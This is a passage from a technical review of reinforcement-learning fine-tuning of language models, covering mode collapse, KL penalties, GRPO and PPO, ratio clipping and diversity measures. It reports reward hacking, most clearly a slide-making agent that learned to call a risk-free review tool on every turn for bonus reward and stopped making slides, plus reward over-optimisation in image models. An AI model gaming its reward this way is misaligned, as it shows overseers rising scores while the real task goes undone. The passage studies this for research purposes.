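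Mode collapse can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts where a model should have chosen evenly among several options, and found that it gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the most likely option's log-probability was more than 14 above an alternative's, making it over a million times as likely. Doubling the sampling temperature, a common way to get more varied output, would halve that gap but still leave the most likely option about 1,100 times as likely as the alternative.

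### Three ways to measure variety

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Developers usually average the policy's entropy over all the tokens in a batch. This takes little extra computation because training already computes the token probabilities, but the average can be low when outputs vary and high when they are alike. For example, if a policy picks one of eight stories at random with its first word and then always writes that story the same way, its total entropy is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, which averages only 0.004 per token over 500 tokens. Another policy might tell the same joke in hundreds of different wordings and have high entropy throughout.

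Counting distinct meanings avoids both mistakes. NoveltyBench does this by sampling several responses to the same prompt and grouping those that mean the same thing. The count depends on the number of responses sampled and on how strict the definition of "the same" is.

For tasks with a checker, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

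$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a policy solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to 53% because the policy has almost stopped solving the harder problem. Pass@k is good at revealing such losses, but it doesn't measure how many different solutions the policy has for a problem, because it depends only on their total probability. A policy that gives the same proof half the time gets the same score as one that divides that half among ten proofs.

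These measures give different results in real experiments too. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with GRPO, the variety of short word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while a measure based on meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026), adding an entropy bonus to GRPO's advantages raised average pass@64 in mathematics for all three models, for one of them from 68.4% to 72.4%. But the share of equations that appeared in only one of the correct solutions to a problem barely changed, at 0.181 versus 0.182.

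### The best policy under the objective

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) first considers reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where the expected reward is highest when the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie, the policy can divide its probability among them in any way, but every other response must get zero. This is true even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, so the paper treats it as a separate problem from reward hacking.

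A learned reward model makes the problem worse because its scores almost never tie. Ten equally good poems would get ten slightly different scores, and the policy that maximizes expected reward would write only the highest-scoring one.

A KL penalty changes which policy is best. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

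To find its maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and

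$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Dividing its probabilities for two responses gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

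Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but an error makes one score 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people would prefer the higher-scored response only 52.5% of the time. The best policy, however, produces it $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as often as the other. This ratio is about 7 to 1 at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.01$, where the other response almost disappears.

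Random errors also reduce variety in this way. They average out in the expected gradient, but $\pi^*$ gives each response a probability that depends on its own score, error included. If many equally good responses start out equally likely, and their scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$, the entropy of $\pi^*$ is lower than the reference model's by about

$$\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

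With $s = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the entropy loss is 2 nats, equivalent to going from 1,000 equally likely responses to about 135. At $\beta = 0.01$ the formula gives 50 nats, much more than the 6.9 nats that 1,000 such responses have in total, so nearly all the probability goes to a few top-scoring responses.

Real training probably does less harm than this. A language model can't adjust the probability of each response separately, so it may be unable to fit errors that have no pattern. Developers also usually stop training long before the policy reaches $\pi^*$.

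### When good answers have equal rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to work out when the best policy gives every good response a high probability. They find that under common settings it doesn't, and they write in the ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". PPO and GRPO would then have the same problem if they used the same reward and penalty, although GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the balance between reward and penalty.

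If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and $\pi^*$ keeps their probability ratio from the reference model, whatever the penalty strength $\beta$. A correct solution that was 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. "Mode collapse" seems too strong a name for this case, because the best policy only preserves an imbalance already in the reference model.

If the rewards differ, $\beta$ determines which response wins. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a response with a reward of 0.75 has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and a better response with a reward of 1 has −5.95. The two are equally likely under $\pi^*$ when

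$$\beta = \frac{1-0.75}{-4.05+5.95} \approx 0.132$$

Above this value of $\beta$, the best policy gives the more familiar response a higher probability, and below it, the better response. In the simulation, the order did switch between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

Some developers use a different penalty in the hope of keeping more variety. The usual one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the reverse KL. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, becomes very large if the policy abandons a response that the reference model often gives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under a forward KL penalty is

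$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal rewards this also keeps the reference model's ratios. If the two responses from the earlier example are the only ones, with scores 0.1 apart, the formulas give:

| $\beta$ | Ratio under reverse KL | Ratio under forward KL |
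|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the type of KL matters less than the rewards, the reference probabilities and the strength of the penalty. Both types concentrate the policy as $\beta$ falls, but in this example the forward KL does so much more slowly. They also cite research suggesting that GRPO may in practice estimate the forward KL, although its designers intended it to estimate the reverse KL.

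Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all responses that score above a threshold. It takes the one among them that is most likely under the reference model, called the anchor $z$, and sets

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

With this reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\bar R(y)/\beta)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp(R(z)/\beta)$ for every response above the threshold, so the best policy gives them all the same probability. Neither reward errors nor real differences in quality among these responses affect their probabilities, so an overrated response that passes the threshold is as likely as a good one.

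GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2 and got the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often.

The chat experiment used a Skywork reward model for training and a different reward model as an outside check:

| Model | Training reward | Outside reward | Distinct answers |
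|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.166 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is clearly more varied than GRPO and RLOO. MARA did no better than GRPO and RLOO on the measure based on meaning. GRPO and RLOO are too close to separate, which is some evidence that dividing by the group's spread didn't reduce variety here.

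The third task was drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and variety is essential. MARA raised the average number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 with one reward function and from 5,433 to 5,635 with another. Broader measures of structural diversity didn't improve.

### Why likely answers crowd out the rest

The experiment with 1 and 2 shows more collapse than the objective can explain. Because the two numbers earn equal rewards, the best policy would keep the starting model's mixture of them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but some settled on 2. The optimization method must have caused at least part of the collapse.

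Lochab and colleagues explain how. The policy samples likely answers more often, so training reinforces them more often, which makes them still more likely. If two correct answers share the advantage $A^+$, they show that each update with $K$ samples and learning rate $\eta$ changes the ratio between them on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta A^+ K\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

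Suppose a policy gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.6. In the simple kind of policy that Shang and colleagues analysed, the push is 0.18 for the first right answer and 0.06 for the second. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the ratio of the first right answer to the second grows from 3:1 to 24:1 by the time the policy is right 99% of the time.

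GRPO's division by the group's spread wouldn't change this result for a single prompt. It scales both pushes equally, so the policy passes through the same ratios at a different speed. RLOO and PPO with an accurate critic would also reach 24 to 1. Lochab and colleagues present the mechanism as a property of GRPO and related methods, but it requires only a policy that learns from its own samples.

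Outputs can start to become alike by chance, even when all the correct answers are equally likely at first. In Lochab and colleagues' small simulation, whichever answer came up more often early on eventually came to dominate. A rare answer also has trouble recovering, because training can reinforce it only when it is sampled. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups.

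One remedy gives a larger share of the total positive advantage to correct answers that have low probability under the policy. It raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO across three models, and raised the share of unique equations from 0.182 to 0.215. Pass@1 stayed about the same for two models and fell by 2 points for the third.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found a similar bias in a full-sized language model. They used GRPO to train a theorem-proving model on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The proof language Lean checked every attempt, so reward-model errors could not have caused the bias. Training clearly improved the success rate with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the original model.

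He and colleagues then took the correct proofs the model had found for the first 800 theorems and compared their probabilities before and after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. They attribute this to the optimiser because GRPO's loss gives no preference to likely proofs. A 20% increase in probability counts equally for any correct proof. The updates from several similar copies of a common proof may outweigh the update from a rare proof sampled once.

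One way to correct this is to reduce the reward for correct proofs to which the policy assigns a high probability. The most likely proof in a group receives 0.75 if it is correct, while a correct proof among the least likely receives almost 1. Taking more gradient steps on each batch also helped, because ratio clipping stops reinforcing common proofs first. With both changes and a stronger KL penalty, the model solved 8,065 of the training theorems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 without training. The number of different proofs fell at first but then recovered, whereas in the other runs it kept falling. In a control run with only the stronger KL penalty, the success rate with many attempts no longer fell below the starting model's but barely exceeded it.

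### A possible feedback loop in GRPO

GRPO divides each response's relative reward by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which could make collapse self-reinforcing. As the responses to a prompt become more alike, their rewards usually do too. The division then scales up the remaining differences, and a larger share of these may be reward-model error. Training can then favour some responses because of those errors, which makes the responses still more alike.

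For a given prompt, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ without also dividing the KL penalty changes the balance between them as much as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$. In the earlier example, two equally good responses have scores 0.1 apart and $\beta = 0.05$. In a group of eight with four copies of each, $\sigma$ is 0.053, so the effective $\beta$ is 0.0027. The best policy would then favour the overrated response by about $10^{16}$ to 1, instead of 7 to 1. The penalty can weaken further as the overrated response becomes more common, because $\sigma$ is only 0.035 in a group with seven copies of it and one of the other.

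The effect depends on the scale of the scores. If a group's standard deviation is above 1, dividing by it makes the penalty stronger relative to the reward, which should help preserve variety.

Exact ties stop the loop because identical rewards give every response an advantage of zero, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) adds that advantages shrink towards zero when the standard deviation of the rewards is smaller than the constant that implementations add to it. But this constant can be as small as 0.000001, so it would rarely matter with a reward model's scores.

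No study seems to have measured the whole loop with a learned reward model. The closest evidence comes from Wang's experiments on household tasks, where a small reward for accurate predictions came to dominate training. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9 with the division and only about 0.1 without it. They could be so large because the software pooled about 200 steps from each group's attempts. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of groups where every attempt failed rose to 100% and stayed there. Training collapsed with 4, 8 and 16 attempts per group, so larger groups didn't prevent it.

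Wang's experiments therefore show that the division can sustain a harmful loop, but only with a reward that the model could influence. Random noise didn't cause the model to get stuck. After the collapse, token entropy rose again, meaning the model's choice of words became more varied, but its behaviour stayed stuck and it still never completed a task.

In chat, the loop seems to explain little of the lost diversity. Removing the division restored little diversity in Li and colleagues' chat experiment, and GX-Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between GRPO and RLOO. A direct test would track the similarity of the responses, the spread of their scores and the reward model's errors on the same prompts, with and without the division.

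### Annotators prefer familiar text

Preference data can also cause collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and call this typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its probability under a model that has had only pretraining, and write the reward as

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

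plus noise that doesn't affect the comparison between responses to one prompt. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two responses are equally good but the reference model produces one three times as often as the other. Without the bias, the best policy keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the exponent to 6 and the ratio to 729 to 1.

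*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but annotators tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. These values can't be used directly in the formula, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, so some of the preference for typical text may reflect real differences in quality.

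Typicality bias, annotators' preference for conventional text, is a systematic error that a better-trained reward model won't remove. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that a reward model that perfectly reproduces annotators' preferences also reproduces this bias, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't help. A policy trained on that reward with either PPO or GRPO would learn the bias.

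Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes and their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and recovered about two thirds of the model's pre-alignment diversity. A model that keeps repeating one joke may therefore still be able to produce many others.

### A slide-making agent that stopped making slides

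Reward hacking and mode collapse can also happen together. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to research and build slide presentations using 14 tools. They used GRPO with ratio clipping but no KL penalty. The reward combined automatic checks with scores from another language model, and each successful action earned a small bonus of 0.01.

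The `review_deck` tool only reported on the state of the presentation and always succeeded. Calls to other tools could fail and reduce the reward. After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of its test assignments, with an average quality of 0.724 out of 1. By step 300, both figures had fallen to zero. At step 1,000, the model called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and didn't make a single slide. Meanwhile, the average training reward rose from about −0.95 to about −0.1.

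Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the collapse to the missing KL penalty, the bonus for risk-free actions and the small groups. With only two attempts per prompt, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so a reward difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 2. All three explanations are plausible, but no run changed only one of these factors. The error in the reward was systematic, since `review_deck` earned its bonus every time.

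The rewards still varied a lot at step 300, which Kumar and Arunachalam first took as a sign of varied behaviour. When they tested the model, they found that the variation came from remnants of its behaviour before training, and that the highest rewards came from calls to `review_deck`.

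## What ratio clipping limits and what it leaves alone

Ratio clipping limits how far one batch of responses can change a token's probability, whether or not the change is in the right direction. PPO and GRPO both clip, so clipping could protect either from a faulty reward model. It also affects how varied their outputs are.

### The clipped objective case by case

PPO's clipped objective depends on $\rho_t$, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which puts the limits on this ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. Working out the minimum in the objective for each sign of the advantage gives

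$$\begin{cases}\min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t & \text{if } A_t > 0\\[2pt] \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon)\,A_t & \text{if } A_t < 0\end{cases}$$

When the advantage is positive, the objective increases with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat above that. The gradient is zero where the objective is flat, so training stops pushing the token's probability up. When the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the ratio falls to 0.8 and is flat below that.

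Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derive the push on the token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. It is approximately $\rho_t(1-\pi_\theta)A_t$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the token's current probability, and it drops to zero past the limit. For a token that had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote the response, this gives:

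| Current probability | Ratio | Push if the advantage is +1 | Push if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.77 | +0.59 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | +0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0.37 | 1.23 | 0 | −0.78 |

Each limit works in only one direction. If a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, training still pushes its probability back up. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays within the limit. A large step can carry it past 1.2, and updates for other tokens can move it further because they change the same weights.

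Every push in the table is either zero or has the same sign as the advantage, so clipping never corrects an advantage with the wrong sign. The padded summary D had an advantage of +0.05 under Dr. GRPO instead of −2.2, so clipping lets training make its tokens about 20% more likely when it should make them less likely. The same 20% limit applies to the tokens of a good response.

### When clipping acts

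At the first gradient step on a new batch, the current policy is the one that generated the responses, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, however extreme the scores are. Summary A's mistaken score of 46 gave it an advantage of 33.65 under Dr. GRPO, so the first gradient from its tokens is 13 times as large as it should be, and clipping does not reduce it.

Clipping can act only after the policy has changed from the version that generated the responses. In the usual case, which Jin and colleagues describe, the software splits a batch into several mini-batches and updates the policy on each in turn, so every mini-batch after the first contains responses from a slightly older policy. Some systems also generate new responses during training, so the responses are already out of date when training uses them. If a developer makes only one update per batch of fresh responses,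 clipping never acts, and PPO's clipped objective gives the same gradient as an unclipped one.

Clipping is useful when training takes many steps on one bad batch. If the reward model malfunctions and greatly overrates a few responses, every further step without clipping makes those responses more likely. Clipping stops the push on each token once that token is about 20% more likely, whether its advantage is 0.05 or 33.65. If the errors are random, the next batch may well push the other way, and a 20% fall after a 20% rise would leave the token at 96% of its original probability.

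A systematic error pushes the same way in every batch. The ratio starts again from 1 each time, because training now compares the policy with its most recent version, which has already moved. A token that rises by 20% in each of ten batches becomes

$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

times as likely. If it started at 1%, it is at 6.2% after ten batches and 38% after twenty. RLHF runs often last for hundreds or thousands of batches. A KL penalty, by contrast, keeps counting the earlier drift, because the reference model stays fixed.

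Even within one batch, the limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole response can change by much more. Suppose ten tokens in a response had probabilities well below 1, and training raises each probability by 20%. The whole response becomes 6.2 times as likely, although no token has passed its limit.

### Clipping rewards, advantages and the critic's loss

PPO software often clips other quantities too, and the results for one kind of clipping don't carry over to another. Reward clipping limits the score itself, before training computes any advantage. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, first subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation, then cut the result off at a threshold $\delta$:

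$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Advantage clipping limits the size of the advantages. Clipping the critic's loss limits how far the critic's predictions move in one update, so it affects the policy only indirectly.

Unlike ratio clipping, reward clipping limits extreme scores directly. It would have cut the mistaken 46 down to $\delta$ before the first gradient step. But it also makes all scores beyond the threshold on the same side equal. Zheng and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.3, among others. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 76% of them lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, so most rewards become either +0.3 or −0.3. The rewards then show little more than whether a response was above or below average.

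Zheng and colleagues tested these techniques on a 7-billion-parameter language model, mostly with Chinese conversations. With a basic version of PPO, the reward kept rising, but human judges and GPT-4 didn't find the responses better. The responses became longer and more predictable, and the policy moved far from the reference model. They call this combination of over-optimisation and lost variety "pattern collapse". It wasn't visible in the training loss, which converged smoothly.

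Normalising and clipping either the rewards or the advantages made training steadier. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation without clipping them didn't help. Even with a reward clipping threshold of 0.3, the reward, the response length and the distance from the reference model kept rising slowly, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that longer training would end in the same collapse. Looser thresholds led to higher rewards late in training, but not to better responses in the human evaluation.

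Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, kept training stable for long. The entropy bonus needed its own cut-off, and changing that cut-off by 10% made training fail, so Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty.

Ratio clipping gets only a short test in an appendix. Changing the clipping value had little effect, and clipping didn't provide the stability that the KL penalty did. The appendix describes the clipped objective as an optional part of PPO, so the run that collapsed may not have used it.

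In another experiment, they replaced the recent policy in the ratio with the fixed reference model, which should prevent small changes from compounding into a large drift. Training fluctuated only late in the run. Adding a KL penalty made it even steadier, but the final policy was worse. This suggests that limiting total drift can stabilise training but also restricts useful changes.

### How often clipping acts

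In ordinary RLHF, most tokens never reach the clipping limit. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, for every combination of dataset and model they tried. When they turned off both ratio clipping and clipping of the critic's loss, the reward rose about as well as before. When they also removed the ratio itself, performance stayed the same or improved slightly. They attribute this to RLHF starting from a model that already writes well, so the policy changes slowly from one batch to the next.

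These results show that PPO can raise the proxy reward without clipping in such settings. They leave open whether clipping affects over-optimisation, because the comparison used the score from the reward model that guided training. Ahmadian and colleagues write that they didn't study over-optimisation.

Newer measurements, from math tasks with automatically checked answers, are lower still. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that GRPO usually clips fewer than 1% of tokens. In their own runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share never exceeded 0.2%. Jin and colleagues trained the same model with four updates per batch, which gives clipping more chances to take effect. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 44.99% with clipping and 44.95% without it.

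Clipping can matter even when it is rare, if it catches the most dangerous updates. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on random rewards without clipping. In the first 100 steps, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark climbed 11 points to 76.6%. At about step 150, however, its gradients exploded and its performance fell sharply. The same model also improved with clipping, and they report no gradient explosion. The collapse without clipping was training instability, which clipping is meant to prevent, rather than over-optimisation.

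### Image generation with a broken upper limit

The best evidence that clipping can reduce over-optimisation comes from image models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, studied models that start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. For each step, training compares how likely the new and old models were to produce the slightly cleaner image that came next. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two models' predictions, $s$ the amount of noise in that step and $\epsilon$ the random noise drawn, the logarithm of the ratio is

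$$\log\rho = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s}$$

The second term averages to zero, but the first can only be negative, so it pulls the ratios below 1. In the runs Wang and colleagues examined, no ratio went above the upper limit at any step. Clipping therefore never limited an update with a positive advantage, although it often limited updates with negative advantages at the last step.

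The average of $\log\rho$ over the old policy's samples is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive in a language model either, although the paper presents the negative shift as a difference from language models. The shift in these image models was unusual because it was strong enough to disable the upper limit completely.

GRPO-Guard removes the first term and rescales the second so that its spread is similar at every step. It also gives the steps more equal weight in the gradient. Wang and colleagues compared it with two existing ways of applying GRPO to image models. For the gold score they averaged three image-quality models that took no part in training, with the untrained image model set to 1:

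| Image model and training reward | Proxy score, original | Proxy score, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, original | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, legible text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, legible text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

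The proxy scores are nearly equal within each row, so GRPO-Guard didn't protect quality just by learning less. When the original method trained on the reward for legible text, the lettering took up more and more of the image while the rest of the scene deteriorated. With PickScore as the reward, the gold score rose, but different random starting points produced nearly the same face. GRPO-Guard kept the faces more varied.

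Besides restoring the upper limit, GRPO-Guard used a lower learning rate, a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and different weights for the steps, each of which could reduce over-optimisation. An experiment on the legible-text task comes closer to isolating the cause. Removing the negative shift, without the rescaling or the new weights, was enough to slow the fall in the gold score considerably. A working upper limit probably accounts for part of this benefit, although removing the shift also slightly changes the gradient of unclipped updates.

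The limit didn't fully prevent over-optimisation. With GenEval as the reward, SD3.5-M still finished 11% below its original gold score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model. All of these runs used group-relative advantages, so they show that a working clip can help GRPO but don't compare GRPO with PPO.

### How clipping changes variety

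Clipping affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability above 83% can never reach the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take its probability past 100%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as a result, the lower limit increases variety and the upper limit reduces it.

Suppose the policy gives a favourite token a probability of 90% and an alternative 10%. If an update lowers the favourite to 87%, the alternative rises to 13% and its ratio is 1.3. The upper limit then stops training from raising the alternative's probability further, even if its advantage is positive. If an update instead raises the favourite to 93%, the alternative falls to 7% and its ratio is 0.7. The lower limit then stops training from reducing the alternative's probability further if its advantage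 is negative. In both cases the favourite's ratio stays between 0.96 and 1.04, well within the limits. The upper limit therefore reduces entropy by holding back unlikely tokens, while the lower limit increases it by keeping them from disappearing.

Park and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy in which one token is almost certain. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token's probability must be nearly 99%. In a small Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The condition is therefore realistic for most positions, but not for those where several tokens are plausible. When they started from random weights, so that all tokens were about equally likely, clipping neither raised nor lowered entropy.

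They also tested the effect in a full language model. After one ordinary update of Qwen2.5-3B, they copied the model and its optimiser state, then gave each copy the same second update with one limit, both or neither. In that single update, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Only the clipping differed between the copies, so it must have caused these changes.

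In Park and colleagues' experiments with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on both sides, the upper limit had the stronger effect. Random errors in a reward model average out of the expected gradient as long as upward and downward pushes are treated alike, but clipping treats them differently. When Park and colleagues replaced the rewards with random numbers, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. They used Dr. GRPO's advantages, which aren't divided by the group's standard deviation, so that division didn't cause the fall. PPO has the same two limits and should show the same effect, although they didn't train with a critic.

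### Raising the upper limit

If the upper limit makes it harder for unlikely tokens to gain probability, raising it should preserve variety. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Many later projects have copied the change.

Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, found that raising the upper clipping limit was essential when they trained Qwen3-8B on Codeforces programming problems. With the usual limits, entropy fell steadily and the model did poorly on test problems. With the upper limit at 1.28, entropy rose and test accuracy improved greatly. In early trials, 1.32 worked better still. They also tried returning to 1.2 for a final phase, reasoning that a model needs variety only while exploring. This helped slightly in mathematics but not in general.

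Jin and colleagues got a more mixed result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used four updates per batch and measured accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.018 | 44.99% | 71.26% |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.539 | 43.96% | 73.80% |
| 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.90% | 67.78% |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.22% | 69.37% |
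| None | None | 0.067 | 44.95% | 71.97% |

Raising the upper clipping limit increased entropy thirtyfold. The model solved more problems when it had 64 attempts (pass@64), but its average accuracy fell by a point. On programming and instruction-following tests, which the training data didn't cover, pass@64 fell from 52.47% to 49.27%, so more entropy evidently doesn't guarantee more useful variety.

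Park and colleagues removed the upper limit completely for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and accuracy to 35.6%. Each figure is the average of three runs. The pass@32 gain from removing the upper limit is nearly twice the typical variation between runs, but the smaller loss from removing the lower limit could be chance.

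Clipping is only a secondary cause of the falling entropy in these experiments. Jin and colleagues' model had an entropy of about 0.37 before training. It still fell to 0.067 without clipping, and to 0.118 with a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect. They attribute most of the fall to tokens with positive advantages, through the same self-reinforcement that Lochab and colleagues found among correct answers. Entropy was 0.015 after training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and 0.884 after training only on those with zero or negative advantages.

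All of these tests used problems with checkable answers. None measured whether a higher upper limit produces more varied stories or conversations, or whether it makes it easier for a policy to exploit a learned reward model. The second is plausible, because unlikely responses that the reward model overrates could also become more probable faster.

### Can clipping turn random rewards into progress?

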